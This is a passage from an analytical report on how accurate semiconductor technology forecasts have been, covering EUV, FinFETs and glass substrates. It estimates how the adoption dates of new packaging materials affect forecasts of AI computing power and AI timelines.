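Some experts forecast only the earliest date a technology could be ready. McLellan recalls a course in late 2015 where academics presented tunnelling transistors and carbon nanotubes. Two industry speakers, from IBM as he remembers it, replied that none of the academics' ideas would be ready before about 2025, because FinFETs and copper had taken ten years to reach production. They were right, since neither device is yet in volume production. They also correctly predicted that 5 nm chips would still use FinFETs and copper wiring.

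Scott Thompson, a former Intel manager, was too pessimistic about Intel's rivals. In May 2011 he expected them to take more than five years to bring FinFETs to market (Lammers, 2011, *Experts*). Samsung's were on sale in a phone in April 2015, a little under four years later. Thompson had reasoned from the eight years that Intel needed, but Samsung and TSMC knew from the start that the design could work in volume, which Intel had not known. In the same article, Chenming Hu of Berkeley correctly expected TSMC to follow Intel.

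The least accurate forecasts were those that said "never". VerWey reports that in 1986 reviewers of an early EUV proposal told the American government that nobody would ever need 0.1-micrometre features in silicon chips. In 2005, a keynote speaker said that no one would ever print a wafer for profit with EUV. McLellan, who wrote the SemiWiki article, reached the same conclusion after watching the expected production date slip. Most participants in the 2016 eBeam survey correctly expected EUV to be in production by the end of 2020.

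Market researchers mostly forecast a year or two ahead. TrendForce, for example, was right to expect that Blackwell would reach volume late.

### The dated forecasts side by side

The table gives the slip factor for each forecast, counted in whole calendar years. A value below 1 means that the technology came early.

| Forecast | Year of forecast | Predicted | Outcome | Slip factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
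| 1994 roadmap: 130 nm chips | 1994 | 2004 | 2001 | 0.7 |
| 1994 roadmap: 70 nm chips | 1994 | 2010 | 2006 (as 65 nm) | 0.75 |
| ITRS: 45 nm chips, with high-k/metal gates | 2005 | 2010 | 2007 | 0.4 |
| ITRS: multiple-gate transistors | 2009 | 2015 | 2011 (Samsung and TSMC 2015) | 0.3 (1.0) |
| ITRS: stacked flash memory | 2011 | 2016 | 2013 | 0.4 |
| Intel: high-k/metal gates | 2003 | 2007 | 2007 | 1.0 |
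| Intel: EUV | about 1998 | 2005–2006 | 2019 (at other companies) | 2.8 |
| Industry expectation: EUV | 2003 | 2009 | 2019 | 2.7 |
| Industry expectation: EUV | 2006 | 2013 | 2019 | 1.9 |
| ITRS: EUV for processors | 2011 | 2015 | 2019 | 2.0 |
| TSMC Europe: EUV problems fixed | 2012 | 2014 | 2019 | 3.5 |
| ITRS: III–V channels | 2009 | 2019 | None by December 2026 | at least 1.7 |
| ITRS: III–V channels | 2013 | 2018 | None by December 2026 | at least 2.6 |
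| ITRS: 450 mm wafers | 2011 | 2015–2016 | Abandoned | – |

These 14 forecasts are not a random sample. People remember the big misses, and five of the rows share one outcome because they all concern EUV.

### Studies of technology forecasts in general

Larger samples give similar results. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018) reviews earlier studies, including one from 2013 by Fye and coworkers. They counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30% of the predicted lead time, so a ten-year forecast could miss by three years either way. The success rate was 38 to 39% for forecasts of both one to five years and six to ten years, and 14% for longer forecasts. Three of the 14 forecasts in the table (21%) pass the same test.

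Forecasts up to ten years ahead had equal success rates, and Fye's test allows a larger error for a longer forecast, so the typical error must have grown roughly in proportion to the lead time. That supports using a slip factor, at least within ten years.

The rate also indicates how wide a forecast should be. Suppose that a technology is as likely to take twice the predicted time as half of it, and that the logarithm of the slip factor follows a normal distribution. A success rate of 38.5% then implies a standard deviation of about 0.61, and 80% of slip factors lie between

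exp(−1.28 × 0.61) ≈ 0.46 and exp(1.28 × 0.61) ≈ 2.2.

A forecast of four years should therefore have an 80% range of about two to nine years. For forecasts beyond ten years, the same calculation gives a range from less than one-ninth of the forecast time to more than nine times it, so the predicted date is of very little use.

Forecasts about computing may be more accurate than that. The same review describes a 2002 study by Albright, who checked predictions made in 1967 about the year 2000. About 80% of those on computers and communications were correct, compared with less than half in every other field. The test was looser than Fye's, because a prediction only had to come true by 2000. Still, the result fits the DRAM figures, where engineers were extending an existing trend.

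### Why some changes come early and others late

Whether a factory could use its existing tools explains most of the pattern. High-k gates mainly required one new type of tool. Kaizad Mistry, who managed Intel's 22 nm programme, told Lammers that FinFETs needed no radically different equipment. EUV needed a machine with 100,000 parts from some 5,000 suppliers, and 450 mm wafers needed a new version of almost every tool. This explanation was made after the fact and rests on only three or four independent cases of each kind, but a forecaster can usually tell in advance whether a factory could use its existing tools for a new material.

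New methods also arrive late because engineers keep finding ways to extend the old ones. The mid-1990s roadmap set a date of 2005 for a new kind of lithography, when the industry expected the old kind to stop working. Chipmakers kept the old kind working by printing each layer in several passes, which was slow but good enough. VerWey cites ASML's estimate that a 7 nm chip takes 34 lithography steps with the old light and nine with EUV. By the early 2000s this extension had made EUV less urgent.

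Forecasters often favor the wrong replacement too. In 1997 a Sematech task force ranked EUV fourth among the candidates for the next kind of lithography, behind methods using X-rays, electrons and ions. None of those three reached volume production of advanced chips. Rhines's list also included lithography with 157 nm light, which the industry expected in 2007 and later dropped.

### Whether roadmaps fulfil themselves

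A roadmap can make its own dates come true if every supplier works towards them. The ITRS committee wrote in 2011 that the roadmap was "not so much a forecasting exercise" as a guide to where research was needed. The committee accepted that people had some reason to call the roadmap a self-fulfilling prophecy, since companies measured themselves against it. The early generations after 1994 fit this view. A company has a good reason to aim for an earlier date than its rivals, such as 2001 if it knows they are aiming for 2004.

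Coordination has helped most when companies needed to agree on a common standard. For 300 mm wafers, toolmakers replaced their own systems for moving wafers around a factory with a common one. The same roadmap also gave dates for III–V channels and 450 mm wafers, and suppliers could agree on those dates even though the III–V crystal wasn't good enough and there was no way to pay for the 450 mm tools. Kyu points out that the roadmaps contained no plans for carrying out the research and left out how markets behave. The 450 mm plan failed for market reasons.

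Red entries in the ITRS tables were targets with no known manufacturing solution. The committee warned that treating them as certain was a serious mistake, but many readers missed the warning. It considered the targets reasonable to use in forecasts only when a solution or workaround existed.

New materials now get less of this help. When the last ITRS came out, Semiconductor Digest explained that only a few companies were still developing leading processes, each with its own secret roadmap. The IRDS continues the public work, but a glass supplier can't use it to find out when TSMC or Nvidia plans to switch.

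### Whether companies announce early on purpose

Companies have reasons to give early dates. In 2012 ASML raised $4 billion for EUV from Intel and $1 billion each from Samsung and TSMC, all of them its customers. Absolics received American subsidies for a glass plant that still has no approved product. A later date might have made this money harder to get.

For EUV, though, the companies' dates were not clearly worse than anyone else's. The two company forecasts in the table have slip factors of 2.8 and 3.5, compared with 1.9 and 2.7 for the industry's expectations and 2.0 for the roadmap. The 3.5 comes from a forecast of only two years, where any delay produces a large ratio. TSMC was also a buyer of EUV machines and had little to gain from promoting them. Most of the error therefore looks like optimism shared across the industry, and asking a neutral expert would not have removed it.

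### How far to shift and widen a forecast

If a change can be made with existing tools, a forecaster does not need to adjust the published date, because the leading company is about as likely to be early as late. Accelerators may still have to wait for TSMC to adopt the change, as they did with FinFETs.

If a change needs new machines or a new material, doubling the remaining lead time is a reasonable correction. A factor of two is near the low end of the EUV figures, but EUV was unusually hard. A range of 1 to 3.5 times the lead time covers every dated EUV forecast in the table. For example, if a supplier promises production in 18 months, the forecaster would expect it in three years, with a range of 18 months to just over five years. The chance that production never starts needs a separate estimate.

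The stage model for glass already includes failed tests and overruns, so doubling its result would count some delays twice. But EUV's planners also had detailed schedules, and those schedules left out some delays. One compromise gives two-thirds of the weight to the stage model and one-third to a version in which everything takes twice as long. The table shows the effect, still assuming a one in five chance that suppliers give up.

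| A glass line reaches full output by the end of | Stage model | With one-third weight on doubled times |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 49% | 33% |
| 2031 | 75% | 51% |
| 2032 | 80% | 58% |
| 2034 | 80% | 70% |

The correction moves the even-odds date from the start of 2031 to the end of that year. It changes the forecast for later years more. In the stage model, glass arrives by 2032 or not at all, while the corrected forecast gives a 12% chance that it arrives in 2033 or 2034. The one-third weight and the one in five chance of giving up are both judgements, and the chance of giving up may be too low given how many of EUV's rivals disappeared.

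## What an adoption date means for forecasts of AI computing power

Forecasters of AI computing power usually multiply the number of chips sold by the performance of each chip. A new material can raise either number, by letting factories make more chips or by making each chip faster. Whether a delay to the material changes the forecast depends on what else limits that number.

### Chips sold times performance per chip

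Few companies publish how many accelerators they sell, so Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* calculates unit sales by dividing each company's chip revenue by an estimated average price. It then converts the units into H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the peak rate at which Nvidia's H100 performs 8-bit calculations.

Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, is a recent example. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Broadcom's shipments in the third quarter of 2026 at about 800,000 chips, or 2 million H100-equivalents. The number of chips rose by 65% in one quarter and their combined computing power doubled, so most of the growth came from making more chips, while the average chip became about 21% more powerful.

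The scarcest input limits how many chips the industry can make. Suppose a year's supply of processor wafers would be enough for N₁ accelerators, packaging for N₂, memory for N₃ and electric power for N₄. If each accelerator has performance P, the computing power added that year is at most

P × min(N₁, N₂, N₃, N₄).

If there is enough packaging for 10 million accelerators and enough memory for 11 million, a new packaging method that adds 20% to packaging capacity raises output by only 10%, because memory then runs out.

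### Which inputs were scarce in 2025

In its component study, Epoch AI looked for the scarcest inputs by comparing what Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used with world supply. For processor wafers, it divided TSMC's revenue from each process by an estimated price per wafer. TSMC earned $8.01 billion from 3 nm wafers in the last quarter of 2025. At about $20,000 per wafer, that implies TSMC sold about 400,000 wafers, and that world supply was about 445,000 if TSMC made 90% of the total. For HBM, Epoch AI used the memory maker Micron's estimate that the market was worth $35 billion in 2025. For CoWoS, it interpolated linearly between outside estimates of year-end capacity.

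Epoch AI estimated demand by multiplying each designer's chip sales by the wafers, packaging and memory that each chip needs, then adding an allowance for unsold stock at Nvidia and AMD. Prices, yields and capacities are uncertain, so Epoch AI gave each a range and drew random values from those ranges thousands of times, as in the stage model for glass.

The four designers used roughly 400,000 advanced processor wafers, or 12% of the total of 3.2 to 3.5 million. They could in principle have obtained eight times as many by outbidding makers of phones and computers. But they already used over 90% of the CoWoS packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so they could not have obtained even 12% more packaging.

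The evidence of a shortage is stronger for CoWoS than for HBM. The CoWoS figure compares use with capacity, so a share above 90% means few lines were idle. The HBM figure compares purchases with sales, and accelerators would account for most HBM sales even in a glut, because few other products use HBM. The wafer estimate seems sound. Epoch AI counts 4 to 13% more TSMC 3 nm wafers than the research firm SemiAnalysis does, a gap far too small to change the conclusion.

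The scarcest input can change quickly. By August 2026, TSMC saw memory and substrates, not CoWoS, as the bottlenecks. A material that takes four years to adopt may therefore arrive after the shortage it was meant to relieve has ended. Glass core substrates might not relieve a substrate shortage even if they arrived in time, because a glass core needs the same wiring layers on both faces as a resin core. They would add to supply only if their makers also added capacity for those layers.

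### Weeks in a working factory, years for a new material

Epoch AI also estimates how long before an accelerator's sale its maker uses each input. The table gives the lags in its methodology.

| Input | Typical lag | Range | Counted from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor wafers | 10 weeks | 8–14 weeks | The finished wafer |
| HBM | 8 weeks | 8–16 weeks | The start of packaging |
| CoWoS | 8 weeks | 6–10 weeks | The start of packaging |

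The component study itself used 16 weeks for processor dies. A forecaster can use either figure to match sales to supply. With a 10-week lag and a 13-week quarter, about 77% (10/13) of the wafers for one quarter's sales come from the previous quarter.

These lags apply to an approved process with working tools and trained staff, so they don't measure how long a new material takes to reach that stage. The median adoption lag of four years is 26 times as long as the packaging lag. A forecaster needs both numbers, because even after customers approve a new packaging line, the first accelerators to enter it will take about two months to ship.

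Chips then have to reach a data centre and be switched on. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* allows for several months between sale and deployment.

### When a new material changes the forecast

Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, it doubles every nine months. The accelerators sold in those years already included new packaging and new memory, such as CoWoS-L and HBM3E. A forecaster who extends the trend and then adds extra growth for glass will probably count its effect twice, because extending the trend already assumes that similar improvements will continue.

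Even a genuine bonus moves the forecast very little. If a material multiplies the performance of every new accelerator by G, sales reach any given level of computing power earlier by

ln(G) / ln(2.5) years.

A gain of 10% brings the date forward by about five weeks, and a gain of 30% by three and a half months.

A material matters more if growth would slow without it. Suppose resin substrates could not support larger packages, and growth in computing power fell from 2.5-fold to twofold a year for two years. Sales of computing power would then reach 2² / 2.5² = 64% of the trend. Preventing that slowdown would add as much computing power as a 56% gain in the performance of every accelerator. The real loss would probably be smaller, since designers can use more packages of the current size, as Nvidia reportedly chose to do with Rubin Ultra.

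The largest recent departure from the trend came in 2023, when sales of computing power grew about sixfold after ChatGPT and GPT-4 had raised demand. This growth did not need a new kind of material. The H100, which led it, used CoWoS and HBM, and both had been in accelerators since 2016. Epoch AI also sees signs that growth has slowed further since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Rubin. It would be a mistake to blame late materials for this apparent slowdown.

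Power and money can limit growth too. Epoch AI found that the computing performance of leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold a year from 2019 to 2025, while their power use and hardware cost doubled each year, so performance per watt improved by about 25% a year. If electricity were the limit, a material that saved power would still help, but panels that only let TSMC make more packages would not add computing power.

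Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June 2026 that capital spending at five large cloud companies was on track to overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Cheaper packaging would help them only slightly. CoWoS packaging costs about $950 for an accelerator like Rubin, so if the accelerator sells for $30,000, free packaging would lower its price by about 3%.

Counting calculations per second may understate what packaging and memory contribute. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. An accelerator running a large model often waits for data from memory, so a package that moves data faster can make it more useful without raising its peak rate.

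### From new chips to installed computing power

New accelerators join a stock of older ones, which slows a material's spread. If a year's sales are S and sales have grown 2.5-fold a year for a long time, the total ever sold is

S + S/2.5 + S/2.5² + … = S / (1 − 0.4) = S / 0.6.

The latest year's sales are therefore 60% of the total. A material used in every new accelerator reaches 60% of all computing power within a year, and one used in 10% of that year's new computing power reaches 6%. The table shows the same calculation for two more years, along with a case where the material's share of new computing power rises from 10% to 40% and then 80%.

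| Share of all computing power ever sold | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| In all new accelerators | 60% | 84% | 94% |
| In 10% of new computing power each year | 6% | 8% | 9% |
| In 10%, then 40%, then 80% | 6% | 26% | 59% |

When sales grow more slowly, the latest year's chips make up a smaller share of the total. If sales grew by half each year, that share would be 33%. The calculation also ignores the delay before chips are installed, which lowers the latest year's share of chips in operation, and the retirement of old chips, which raises it.

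Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, shows that turnover can be this fast. According to Epoch AI, Hopper chips made up 3% of the computing power of all Nvidia's AI chips in the first quarter of 2023, 49% a year later and 77% by the end of 2024. Nvidia's total grew about fourfold over that whole period, so chips added during it would make up about 75% of the total. A material can keep spreading for longer than a chip generation does, because later generations may use it too.

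These figures also show how a mistake about the adoption date would affect computing power. Suppose a material makes every new accelerator 20% faster and arrives a year later than forecast. At the end of that year, the world would have had 12% more computing power if the material had arrived on time. With computing power growing 2.5-fold a year, making up that difference takes about six weeks.

A small supplier's delay matters even less. If a new material makes 10% of new accelerators 20% faster, it adds 1.2% to total computing power after a year of sales, which is less than a week of growth.

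### Adoption dates and AI timelines

Some forecasters expect AI itself to change much sooner than the materials in its hardware. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, predicts when an AI company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the world's best human ones. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote that they all expected this to happen in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down a great deal.

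Most of the materials and packages described here could not be in volume production by then. CoPoS may start in the second half of 2028, silicon carbide might reach its first accelerator around 2030, and there is an even chance that a glass line will be at full output by the end of 2031. Intel's EMIB-T is the closest, with volume shipments forecast to begin between late 2027 and 2028. Customers choose packages at least a year ahead, so they had chosen most of their 2027 packages by the end of 2026. If the forecast is right, developers will reach that point using today's materials, and new ones could affect only how fast computing power grows afterwards.

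The 2027 forecast is disputed. It draws on an estimate by METR, a research group that tests AI models. METR estimates that the AI developer Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. METR would not have been surprised if progress were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but the company redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders cannot check it.

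In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the commentator thezvi puts the chance of such an AI in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Naam is more sceptical in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks in real work than the forecasts predict, and that the gap is growing.

Sarma and colleagues found in early 2026 that prediction markets and models based on computing power put human-level AI in the 2030s. Panels and perhaps glass could be in use before then. But a material that made every accelerator 20% faster would bring a given level of computing power forward by only about two and a half months. Forecasts of AI progress move by much more than that. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the project's director, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median date for an AI that could replace a company's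 software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028 within about three months.

Materials matter more to a long-range forecast if it assumes that hardware growth will slow. According to a reply on the AI Futures Project's blog, computing power grows more slowly in the later years of the project's model. If new materials kept growth near 2.5-fold into the 2030s, the model would underestimate computing power in those years.

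### Whether AI can shorten the lags

AI might also bring forward the dates when new materials reach production. Chen, Cong and colleagues (2026) write in *AI+HW 2035* that AI changes in months while hardware takes years, and they want to use AI at every stage of chip design to close the gap. The group, which includes researchers from Nvidia, Google, AMD and SK hynix, aims to make AI 1,000 times as efficient in ten years, which means doubling its efficiency every year. That goal covers hardware and software together, and the paper does not measure how much AI has shortened any lag.

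Design tools provide the most dramatic figures. The software company Synopsys reported that AI made one part of chip design up to 50 times as fast. Wang (2026), in *Between Spark and Silicon*, warns against applying such figures to a whole project. If AI makes a fraction f of the work s times as fast and the steps follow one another, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

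In Wang's example, AI makes a fifth of the work 20 times as fast, but the whole project becomes only 1.235 times as fast. Even if AI did that fifth instantly, the project would be only 1.25 times as fast.

The same reasoning applies to the 39-month plan for glass. The table assumes that AI could speed up 17 of those months, mostly spent finding faults and adjusting the process. It leaves the rest unchanged, including about two months of standard reliability tests and most of the time for delivering and installing tools.

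| Step | Normal time | Part AI might speed up | Total if AI halves that part | Total if AI removes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualification | 9 months | 7 months | 5.5 months | 2 months |
| Line expansion | 18 months | 4 months | 16 months | 14 months |
| Ramp | 12 months | 6 months | 9 months | 6 months |
| All steps | 39 months | 17 months | 30.5 months | 22 months |

Starting in December 2026, the line would normally reach full output in March 2030. It would do so in June 2029 if AI halved the engineering work, and in October 2028 if AI removed it entirely. The two earlier dates depend on a guess about how much of the schedule is engineering work, but both fall after 2027. Halving the engineering work would save 8.5 months, slightly less than a supplier could save by expanding its line during qualification.

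AI could save more time by preventing failures than by speeding up each step. Wang cites a 2024 industry survey in which only 14% of chip projects had working silicon on the first attempt. Every failed attempt adds months in the factory. In the stage model, glass has a 40% chance of failing a test, which would add 12 months, so halving that chance would save 2.4 months on average.

Simulation and defect analysis are the most promising uses of AI in the factory. *Physics-informed generative AI for semiconductor manufacturing* (Banad and Sharif, 2026) describes AI that proposes process settings and creates artificial images of defects to train inspection software. Some systems generate a design first and reject it if a physics simulation shows it will not work. Others use the simulation to steer the AI while it generates the design, so they waste less effort on impossible designs.

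These methods will probably work least well on a new material. Factory data are scarce and secret, and a glass or silicon carbide line would have even fewer past defects for the software to learn from than a silicon line. Banad and Sharif note that software trained on artificial defects can fail when a new supplier or a worn part changes the real ones. They also consider independent qualification, including reliability tests, necessary however good the AI becomes.

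Crystal growth is harder to speed up. AI might find better furnace settings, but each trial would still take a full furnace run. More furnaces would allow more trials at once, but they would not shorten the sequence in which each wider crystal is grown from a seed taken from the one before.

A 1,000-hour reliability test takes about six weeks, however quickly engineers analyse the results. Customers could accept a simulation instead, but they test unfamiliar materials partly to discover failures that nobody has modelled. Better planning, and perhaps eventually robots, may speed up construction. For now, delivery times for packaging tools depend on toolmakers' capacity and suppliers.

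AI could also shorten the lags by making accelerators more valuable. If buyers would pay much more for each one, a packager could profitably ship at a yield that would normally be too low, and suppliers could order tools before qualification and build several lines at once. According to Gargini's rule, spending more money cannot shorten development, but it can pay for overlapping steps and wasted parts. A memory shortage would weaken this effect by making failed packages more costly.

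AI may save the most time on materials that are still in the laboratory. Intel's research on high-k gates took about seven years, including two spent on films that its deposition methods had spoiled. AI that suggested the cause earlier, or ruled out poor candidates by simulation, could have saved years. Glass, panels and silicon carbide need little more research of this kind, so AI is more likely to speed up the adoption of the materials that come after them.
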